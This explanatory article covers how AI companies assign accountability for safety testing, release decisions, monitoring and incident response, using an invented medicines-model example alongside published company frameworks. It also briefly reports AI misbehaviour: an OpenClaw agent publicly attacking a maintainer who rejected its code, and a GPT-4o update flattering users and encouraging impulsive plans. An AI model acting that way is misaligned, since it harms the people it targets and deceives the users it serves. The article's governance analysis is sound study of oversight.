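# Internal accountability for AI safety in testing, monitoring after release and incident response

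## What it means to be accountable for AI safety inside a company

Internal accountability for AI safety is how a company divides the work of keeping its AI systems safe and decides who must explain that work to someone with the power to object. The work includes testing a system before release, monitoring it afterwards and responding when something goes wrong. Ideas about how to divide it come from moral philosophy, the study of government, and risk management in industries such as banking. AI companies were late to take up these ideas. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that it was not always clear whether the engineers, the compliance department or a governance team was responsible for managing AI risk.

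### An invented example

Imagine that a company called Larkfield has a model, Tern, that answers questions about medicines. Six weeks before release, Larkfield's test team holds 200 long conversations with Tern. In four of them, after some coaxing, Tern's replies endorse a dangerous dose of a common painkiller as safe. The tester who sees this has to write up the result and get it to someone who can hold the release. It is less clear who is accountable for what happens next. If the report sits unopened in a shared folder, the tester has arguably done the job, even though the company has learned nothing from the test.

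The product team wants to ship, so its engineers add a filter that blocks advice on high doses, rerun a few of the bad conversations, and release the product. Somebody decided that the filter was good enough. If the head of product made that decision, there is a person to question later, but if it was made in a meeting of eleven people where nobody objected, there is only a record of the meeting.

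Three weeks later, the monitoring team has 31 complaints about wrong doses, which it has filed under "answer quality", as instructed. Nobody on the team has seen the four test conversations, so the complaints look like ordinary grumbling. Someone should compare the complaints with the test conversations, but Larkfield has never made anyone responsible for doing so.

At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, an alert wakes the on-call engineer. An update to another part of the software has disabled the filter. She can switch off Tern's medicine answers for every customer, including a pharmacy chain that uses them for its night-time advice line, or she can wait and ask on Monday. She is clearly the person who must act, but it is unclear whether she is allowed to, and this is a bad time to work that out. She waits, and on Sunday a customer of the pharmacy takes too much medicine and ends up in hospital.

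### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. People can share it or pass it to someone else. The test team was responsible for testing, and the engineer was responsible for the alert.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can question and judge them, after which the decision-maker may face consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which calls the one who must explain the "actor" and the one who questions and judges the "forum". Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his forum can be a court, an audit office or simply a superior, so the definition carries over to a company fairly easily. A middle manager at Larkfield is an actor towards the executives above and a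 forum for the engineers below.

Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because publishing information obliges nobody to face questions from anyone in particular. A dashboard that everyone at Larkfield can open makes no one accountable for what is on it. Giving orders is control, and accountability starts only when somebody has to justify what they did. Bovens also requires possible consequences, which can be as informal as a damaged reputation or as blunt as a veto. The forum need not impose them itself. A safety committee with no power of its own can still hold the head of product to account, but only if its findings reach someone who will act on them, such as the chief executive.

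Liability is the legal duty to pay, stop or be punished for harm or for breaking a rule. It can exist without the other two. Larkfield might settle with the injured customer without anyone inside the company ever having to explain the filter. The reverse also happens. If the customer had checked with a pharmacist and come to no harm, there might be nothing to sue over, but the head of product would still owe the chief executive an explanation for releasing based on a few reruns. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, and that asking only who must legally pay leaves out much that is useful.

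The vocabulary is not settled. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for instance, treats liability as part of accountability. Bovens notes that French, German and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility", which matters when a European company translates its policies.

### Providers and deployers

Larkfield is Tern's provider because it developed the system and placed it on the market under its own name. The pharmacy chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Every question above also applies to the pharmacy in some form. Someone there chose to put Tern on the night line, and someone should have been reading the transcripts.

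Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that under European law, a deployer takes on the role and obligations of a provider if it rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's system for a use the law classes as high-risk.

Having two companies involved also makes it easy to avoid blame. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 AI professionals. One of them, a machine-learning engineer, imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and thought AI developers could similarly say they were only using someone else's component.

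### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is hard to pin moral responsibility for what a government does on any one official, because many officials contribute in many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. By "moral responsibility" he meant something close to deserved blame, which is different from having a task.

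*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) later examined the problem in large organisations of all kinds. It adopts the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Nobody at Larkfield seems responsible by this standard, because the tester reported the result, the monitoring team had never heard of it, and the engineer believed she had no authority.

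Thompson rejects many such excuses. One is "if I hadn't released it, someone else would have". If that excused the head of product, it would excuse anyone else who released it too, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance excuses only those who were not negligent in being ignorant. Executives can be responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong reasons to finish fast. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the options, which is a weaker excuse than having no choice.

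Even so, Thompson concedes that all the individual faults in a large disaster can add up to less than the damage. Blaming only individuals may lead the company to punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or to let a senior figure "take responsibility" without facing consequences. But if the company alone is blamed, everyone inside it is equally guilty or equally excused.

Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to cut through:

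- **The organisation as a whole.** A regulator that fines Larkfield does not need to know who was in the meeting.
- **The person at the top.** The chief executive answers for everyone, then questions her own subordinates. This is quick, though she may have known nothing about the filter.
- **Any member.** Each employee answers for the whole company. Bovens thinks this morally crude except in small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.
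- **Each according to contribution.** Bovens finds this the fairest basis for judging people. It is also the most laborious, because someone has to establish who did what.

The last of these depends heavily on records. Without a note of who accepted the filter and on what evidence, an investigator at Larkfield would have only the other three.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument that the problem arises at several levels at once. No one person in a company is responsible for all the decisions behind its software, and different groups build different modules. Programs depend on other programs, as Tern's filter did, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability: treating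 bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that writers such as Thompson conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in principle, and they attribute the mistake to method. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of reused models as technically hard but possible. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can be held accountable unless the arrangement itself changes.

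Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. This is a real gap in accountability, but the case is not a close match for a company, which has a payroll and an organisation chart and can change both. For Larkfield, the pessimists' argument leads to much the same recommendation as Thompson's, which is to change the structure.

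### Why AI makes it worse

Cooper and colleagues describe the many groups that work on a model. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and another group monitors it in use. Harm can start at any of these stages and grow at later ones. Some of these groups work at other companies, since developers often build on a general-purpose model that someone else trained. If Larkfield had bought the base model for Tern from a bigger laboratory, the four bad conversations might stem from training data that nobody at Larkfield has seen.

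Developers of statistical models have an excuse that developers of older software mostly lacked. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can call any particular misdiagnosis expected. Larkfield's head of product could likewise say that four failures in 200 conversations is a 2% rate, known in advance. That may describe the model fairly, but it leaves out who decided that 2% was acceptable for painkillers.

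Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two ways that time makes accountability harder. At any given moment, a system may act faster than people can oversee it. Over months, the means of holding anyone to account weaken as developers hand over their work and the model changes. Quick releases make both problems worse. If Larkfield's tester moves to another project before the complaints arrive, there may well be no one left on the original project who remembers those four conversations.

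Dividing the work among separate teams can also leave a fault unfixed. Suppose Tern can be made to give a dangerous answer. If a tester coaxes it out, Larkfield files it as a safety finding. If an outsider does so on purpose, it goes to security as an attack. If a customer stumbles on it, product support logs a complaint. Each team can work diligently through its own queue while the same fault remains in all three.

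Making someone formally responsible does not help if they lack the authority to intervene, a situation Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility". The on-call engineer is in exactly this position. Nguyen and colleagues found nominal responsibility in three passages of the literature and three of the interviews, but they warn that such counts do not measure prevalence.

### How written assignments entered the field

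Thompson proposes that an organisation appoint particular people in advance to watch over its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many hands caused the disaster. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands", with more exact duties. He also admits that overseers need to be independent of the people they oversee, yet learn much of what they need to know by being close to them.

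Banks and other industries already used the three lines model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who challenge them and from the auditors who check both. Schuett proposed it for AI companies in 2022. AI companies made their first joint promise on internal accountability two years later, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed initially, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and others had joined by February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA, commits them to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Each also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

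The Seoul text meets only part of Bovens's definition. It provides for actors and for explanations to the public and governments, but it is voluntary and sets no consequence for a company that falls short.

Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every governance point would have scored 75%, so impossible standards don't explain the low median. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only published documents, and a company's internal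 rules may be clearer or looser.

Lawmakers have since built on these documents, and three texts matter most:

- **The EU AI Act** regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities; it applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.
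- **The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI** is a document that providers of models with "systemic risk" can sign to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.
- **SB 53**, a California law, requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as one.

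## How companies divide safety duties among owners, advisers and auditors

The three lines model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which poor risk management had helped cause. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022 he found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories followed the model, so he worked out what it would look like if they adopted it.

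### Who sits in each line

The first line is the people who build and sell the product. Schuett also makes them responsible for managing its risks, which means finding them, estimating how likely and how bad they are, reducing them, and keeping within the law. Responsibility starts with the manager of a single AI product at a big technology company, or with the senior researcher who leads a project at a research laboratory. It then passes up through middle managers to the executive in charge of product development or research. At Larkfield, the invented company with the medicines model, it would run from Tern's product manager to the head of product.

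Advisers make up the second line, typically the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They supply expertise that product managers lack, draft policies and train staff. They also monitor how well the owners manage risk, and object when they think the work is inadequate. A chief risk officer alone is accountable for the risk management process, while the executive in charge of the product remains accountable for the risks themselves.

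The third line is internal audit, a unit that works independently of management, assesses the owners and the advisers, and reports to the board.

Suppose Larkfield had used the model when its testers found the four bad conversations. The board has already delegated managing Tern's risks to the executives. Tern's product manager enters the finding in the risk register, a running list of known risks with an owner for each, and proposes the filter. The chief risk officer's team asks how many conversations the engineers reran with the filter on. If they reran only a few, the team tells the product manager that this is too little evidence. The head of product can release Tern anyway, because advisers in this model don't have the power to decide. But the chief risk officer reports separately to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee, so the board can hear of the objection from someone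 other than the person who overruled it. Months later, an internal auditor checks the file to see whether anyone asked how many conversations were rerun.

A team's place in the model depends on what it may decide, not on its name. Schuett gives the example of a legal team, which belongs with the owners if it is responsible for making sure the company complies with the law, but with the advisers if it only writes opinions. He is wary of giving advisory duties to a company's existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as managing risk. He also thinks a big company should widen the job of its present risk team, which mostly deals with lawsuits and reputation, before creating a separate one for AI.

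He gives that last piece of advice because sharing responsibility among more people dilutes it. For the same reason, he thinks it is often a bad idea for two or more executives to share ultimate responsibility for AI risk, though they can. He does not elaborate, but the problem could arise at Larkfield if the head of research answered for how Tern was trained and the head of product for how it was sold. If Tern gave a wrong dose because a weak filter had let through bad training data, each executive could blame the other's part of the work. A single executive could not shift the blame this way, but she would have to answer for work that someone else runs from day to day, so she would need the authority to see it and change it.

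### Criticisms of the model

Most of the criticisms concern how people behave in these roles. Schuett summarises a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto on the model's failures in finance. Owners often had more to gain from profit than from caution. Advisers worked so closely with the profit-makers that they adopted their attitude to risk, or they lacked the skill to challenge them. This lack of skill could be worse at an AI company, where the people who best understand a new AI model are usually the ones who built it.

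Advisers also depend on owners for information and may not realise when something is missing. If Tern's product manager had left the four conversations out of the register, the chief risk officer would not have known to ask about them. Internal auditors can look for themselves, but Schuett concedes that people in other industries often find that audit steps in too late.

Other critics object that the extra layers add cost and bureaucracy, or that they give a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation, wrote in 2018 that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

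Schuett takes these complaints seriously but doesn't think they discredit the model as a whole. Practitioners have revised it over the years, and the alternatives mostly add to it. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of public supervisors and external auditors, and others have proposed five "lines of assurance", which may only make things more complicated. The details of his own proposal better address the worry about several people being in charge. Many people may check a risk, and he prefers too much checking to too little for catastrophic risks, but one executive is accountable for the risk and one officer for the process. The worry about incentives is harder to address because reorganising a company does not change what it pays its product managers to do.

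There is very little evidence on whether dividing duties among owners, advisers and auditors reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that followed the practices of owners and advisers more closely did better financially. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Neither result shows that this division of duties reduced harm. Past scandals are weak evidence against it because companies may have applied it badly, and its popularity is weak evidence for it because companies may have copied it out of habit.

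The remaining argument rests on plausibility. Unless a company systematically assigns responsibility for risks, some risks have no owner, and two teams can each assume the other is handling a risk. Larkfield's 31 complaints fell into such a gap. Schuett thinks the model would probably uncover some of these gaps, but he admits that no public data show how many AI incidents they cause.

### Owners, officers and committees

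A company that adopts the model still has to turn it into specific jobs. Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, looked for five of them in companies' safety frameworks. The most basic is the risk owner, a named manager who is accountable for keeping a particular risk within agreed limits. A management risk committee, made up of executives, sits above the owners and makes decisions about risk. An advisory group with expertise in risk meets regularly but only makes recommendations. An executive risk officer ensures that the whole process runs properly and has enough staff. A central risk function, which is a team, coordinates all the work.

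Stelling and colleagues add that the officer must not also be the risk owner. An officer who approves a release and later checks whether it followed the policy is checking her own decision. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for systems built around AI agents, contains a similar rule. One person may not both write and audit a policy for the same part of the system, but may do the two jobs for separate parts if the company declares the arrangement. This looser version would suit a small company that can't afford two specialists.

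Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest case of a role that is hard to classify. Under the May 2025 version of the company's policy, the officer approved relevant decisions to train or deploy models and also oversaw how the company carried out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this made the officer an owner or an adviser. The officer still combines these duties in version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit has outside experts grade AI companies. The officer approves relevant decisions, but the chief executive makes the final decision. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations.

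Anthropic has partly addressed the conflict. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. These channels suit misconduct better than honest misjudgement. If the officer approves a model in good faith but on thin evidence, nobody has broken a rule, and catching the mistake takes a colleague whose job is to challenge the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that the May 2025 policy provided for internal and external feedback but did not establish a standing group with that job.

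However, one argument for the combined role is that an officer who can refuse approval has more influence than one who can only object. Taking that power away could leave the company less safe. Anthropic could let the officer keep it, treat the officer as an owner, and appoint someone else to challenge the officer's decisions.

### A worked responsibility matrix

Job titles alone don't settle who does what in a given situation, so many companies draw up a responsibility matrix, known as RACI after its four headings. The person *responsible* does the work. The person *accountable* approves it and answers for it, which is a narrower use of the word than Bovens's. Those *consulted* give their views before the decision, and those *informed* hear about it. These matrices can be large. The one in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* has 14 activities and ten columns of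 roles and control functions. Larkfield could begin with four activities.

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Test team | Head of testing | Outside toxicologist | Head of product, chief risk officer |
| Release decision | Tern's product manager | Head of product | Head of testing, chief risk officer | Chief executive, head of monitoring |
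| Post-release signal | Monitoring team | Head of monitoring | Test team | Head of product, chief risk officer |
| Emergency shutdown | On-call engineer | Duty manager | Nobody beforehand | Head of product, chief risk officer, pharmacy chain |

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For Tern, the test might check whether a user could get a workable plan for a poisoning. The head of testing is responsible for the test and does not report to the head of product. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends managing testing separately from development so that testers can independently correct the developers' course.

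Tern's product manager gathers the evidence for the release, and the head of product decides. The head of product must consult the head of testing first, so the four bad conversations can no longer be left unopened in a shared folder.

When signs of a possible problem appear after release, such as a run of complaints about wrong doses, the monitoring team has to consult the test team, which would recognise them. In the original story, nobody compared the complaints with the test results.

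The duty manager is a senior person on a rota whom the engineer can reach at any hour. She has approved in advance any shutdown the engineer makes in good faith, and she is accountable for it afterwards. The engineer does not consult anyone before a shutdown, because doing so in the middle of a weekend night would mostly cause delay.

Suppose that Larkfield, as an extra safeguard, makes the chief risk officer accountable for the release alongside the head of product. The head of product may take the officer's signature to mean that the filter is safe, while the officer takes the head of product's signature to mean that the engineers have tested it properly. After the customer's overdose, each could reasonably say that they had relied on the other. Larkfield can still require two signatures if each covers a different question. The chief risk officer could be accountable for whether the test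 evidence is complete and the head of product for the decision to release based on it, with a separate row for each.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* may leave it unclear who is accountable for approving a model. The framework, which reached its second version in April 2026, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve a model, but deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the Chief AI Officer always makes the final decision, that officer alone is accountable and the director acts on the officer's behalf. If the director can approve a model alone, it is unclear who is accountable, and the director would be judging their own work because they also carry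 out the risk assessments.

A different fault, which is harder to spot, is making someone accountable without giving them the power to act. Suppose Larkfield makes the head of monitoring accountable for emergency shutdowns because her team sees the alerts first. The matrix looks sound because it still names one accountable person. But only the product team's engineers have access to the switch, and company rules require the head of product to agree before anyone cuts off a paying customer. When an alert comes, the head of monitoring can only phone the people who can act, and she later has to explain a delay she couldn't have shortened.

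Larkfield couldn't find this by rereading the matrix, because a RACI chart lists roles but not powers. It also needs a statement of decision rights, which sets out who may approve, stop, restrict or restart each activity. It should then test the switch, because someone with permission to use a system may not have a working password for it.

### What companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues checked how much of this appears in the 12 published safety frameworks. They scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

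The scores for the five jobs were low, though for most of them at least one company scored well.

| Job | Highest score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | 4 of 12 |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | 9 of 12 |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| Advisory group | OpenAI, 90% | 6 of 12 |
| Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | 9 of 12 |

Microsoft earned its score by delegating authority over risk to designated senior executives. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its general counsel, and its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. The median score was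 0% for both the risk committee and the risk officer.

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but only three scored that high on naming risk owners. Many have written down a decision procedure without clearly saying who is responsible for the risk.

The median company scored 20% for governance overall, 55 percentage points below the score for the best practices of all 12 companies combined. This was the widest gap of the four areas in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted practices that already exist. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators developed risk committees and internal audit long ago, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI. Companies at the forefront of the technology did not consistently score higher. Anthropic led with 49%, but Google DeepMind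 (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) fell below the median.

G42's results need some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Stelling and colleagues also gave G42's governance board high marks as the body that makes risk decisions and partial credit as a body that can challenge management's decisions. By their own reasoning about the risk officer, one board shouldn't do both jobs for the same decision.

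A larger limitation is that companies do not always follow the documents that the study scored. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report it had promised in its framework. The criteria also give credit for having a process, even a poor one, so a company could score well for a risk committee that never rejects anything. And a company with less capable models may find it easy to publish strict rules that it does not expect to need.

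### Changes in 2026

The frameworks have changed since Stelling and colleagues scored them. Their study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced with a third version in February 2026. The most useful update is the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026 and uses SaferAI's criteria to review frameworks. A panel of seven experts gave letter grades for broad areas, not percentages for each job. The grade for safety frameworks combines governance with risk identification, analysis and treatment.

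On that grade, Anthropic rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to B-, and Meta rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C and xAI from D+ to D. These changes are small, and governance may account for only part of them.

The descriptions behind the grades are more informative than the grades themselves. Meta scored 10% for risk owners in the SaferAI study, but it would probably score higher today because it now names the two executives in charge of assessing and approving models, although it is unclear who has the final say. Its framework refers to "all lines of defense", according to the Future of Life Institute, but describes no internal or external audit.

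Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who oversees its response to a dangerous capability. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review the response. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", and version 3.1, from April 2026, still does not identify the role that makes the decision. The company may know who decides, but outsiders cannot tell which person or office to question. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company establish clear authority over decisions and appoint an executive risk officer.

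xAI's framework, from August 2025, provides for risk owners who must act to reduce the risks that the company identifies. It does not define who decides whether to deploy a model. An owner at xAI could therefore be in the position of Larkfield's head of monitoring, with a risk to answer for and no clear power over the release that creates it.

Four of the nine companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had published no safety framework at all.

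The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would strengthen the group, but its recommendations would become decisions that it would have to answer for. OpenAI would then need someone else to question the group.

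## Who tests a model and who decides to release it

The difference between advising and deciding matters most just before a launch, when someone has to approve or reject the release based on test results. At a large AI company, testers run the evaluations, someone writes up the results, reviewers judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and an executive accepts the remaining risk. Each relies on what the previous person wrote, so an early omission can go unnoticed all the way to release.

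### From test results to reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out these steps in some detail. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

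OpenAI's staff design the tests or adopt them from elsewhere. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. To try to match what a determined attacker could get from the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubts remain, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts.

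The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk.

The framework does not specify who writes either report. This matters because the author chooses which odd results to mention, and the omission also makes changes inside the company harder to follow. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the framework assigned the reports to a particular role, outsiders could at least ask who now held it.

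Reviewers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, because they can't judge from the scores alone how likely it is that the tests seriously underestimated the model. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and it disclosed the gaps in its internal report.

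### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the descriptions of possible harm that the tests are based on. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a particular model, and it assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Its proposals must be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

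OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts the remaining risk and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles their disagreements. A chief executive could therefore replace an adviser who objected too often, without overruling one. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its safety committee can demand information.

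OpenAI keeps a record of the reports and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish what it tested and why it went ahead. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might not learn that the chief executive had overruled the group, though employees could find out by asking for the summary.

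OpenAI's second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), exists mainly to meet legal requirements. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A written justification would have helped at Larkfield, the invented company whose engineer waited all weekend after a safety filter failed. If the head of product had written "acceptable as long as the filter is working", the engineer would have known that the approval had lapsed.

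A company's written promises are useful to outsiders only if it keeps them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. OpenAI may have done the assessments privately, but outsiders cannot question assessments they have not seen.

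The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. This is close to the excuse that Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done it anyway. The clause is more defensible than that excuse because OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The change must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Someone who wants to launch could still use the clause to argue for weaker safeguards, so it matters who checks the conditions.

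Parts of the framework are now out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the document, a change that *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to rate a new model in *Path to Astra* (2026). An OpenAI document published on 18 November keeps the advisory group and the board's safety committee in much the same roles, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to the framework by early December, so the April 2025 text remains its fullest public account of who decides to release a model.

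### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer gives approval before the chief executive makes the final decision. Anthropic lists no change to the officer's role in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the policy doesn't make clear what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If a release needs both approvals, the officer has a veto. If the chief executive can go ahead anyway, the officer's role is closer to that of OpenAI's advisory group than the title suggests. A company can avoid this ambiguity by adding one sentence about what happens after a refusal.

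Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, to the post in October 2024. The post does not appear in the company's log of policy changes, so a later change of officer might not either. A chief scientist is well placed to notice a weak test, but also has a stake in the research that produced the model, even without sales targets.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models together. A report on all the models can reveal risks that separate reports would miss, but it is less suited to deciding whether to release a single model, because that decision requires current evidence about that model. Version 3.3 refined Anthropic's approach to updates on individual models between the regular reports.

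Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers help the trust question a decision but don't let it stop a release.

Judgement plays a growing part in these decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it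 cannot rule this out. Both approaches are cautious, but someone must still decide how much doubt warrants caution, and who that person is and what they stand to gain matter more when test results are less conclusive.

### Four other companies

The public texts of other large developers tend to be less specific.

| Company and date of text | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
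| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, who prepare a recommendation | Designated senior executives or their delegates |
| Meta, April 2026 | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | An unnamed "governance function" | Not identified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not defined |

Microsoft's arrangement most resembles OpenAI's, since staff recommend and executives decide. Meta's is closer to Anthropic's because so much depends on one or two people. *All the lab's AI safety plans* recorded in 2025 that Google DeepMind's councils, which the company used to name, approved its plan for responding to a dangerous capability rather than the release of a model. Google DeepMind could have approved a plan without naming anyone to decide later whether it had worked.

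### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

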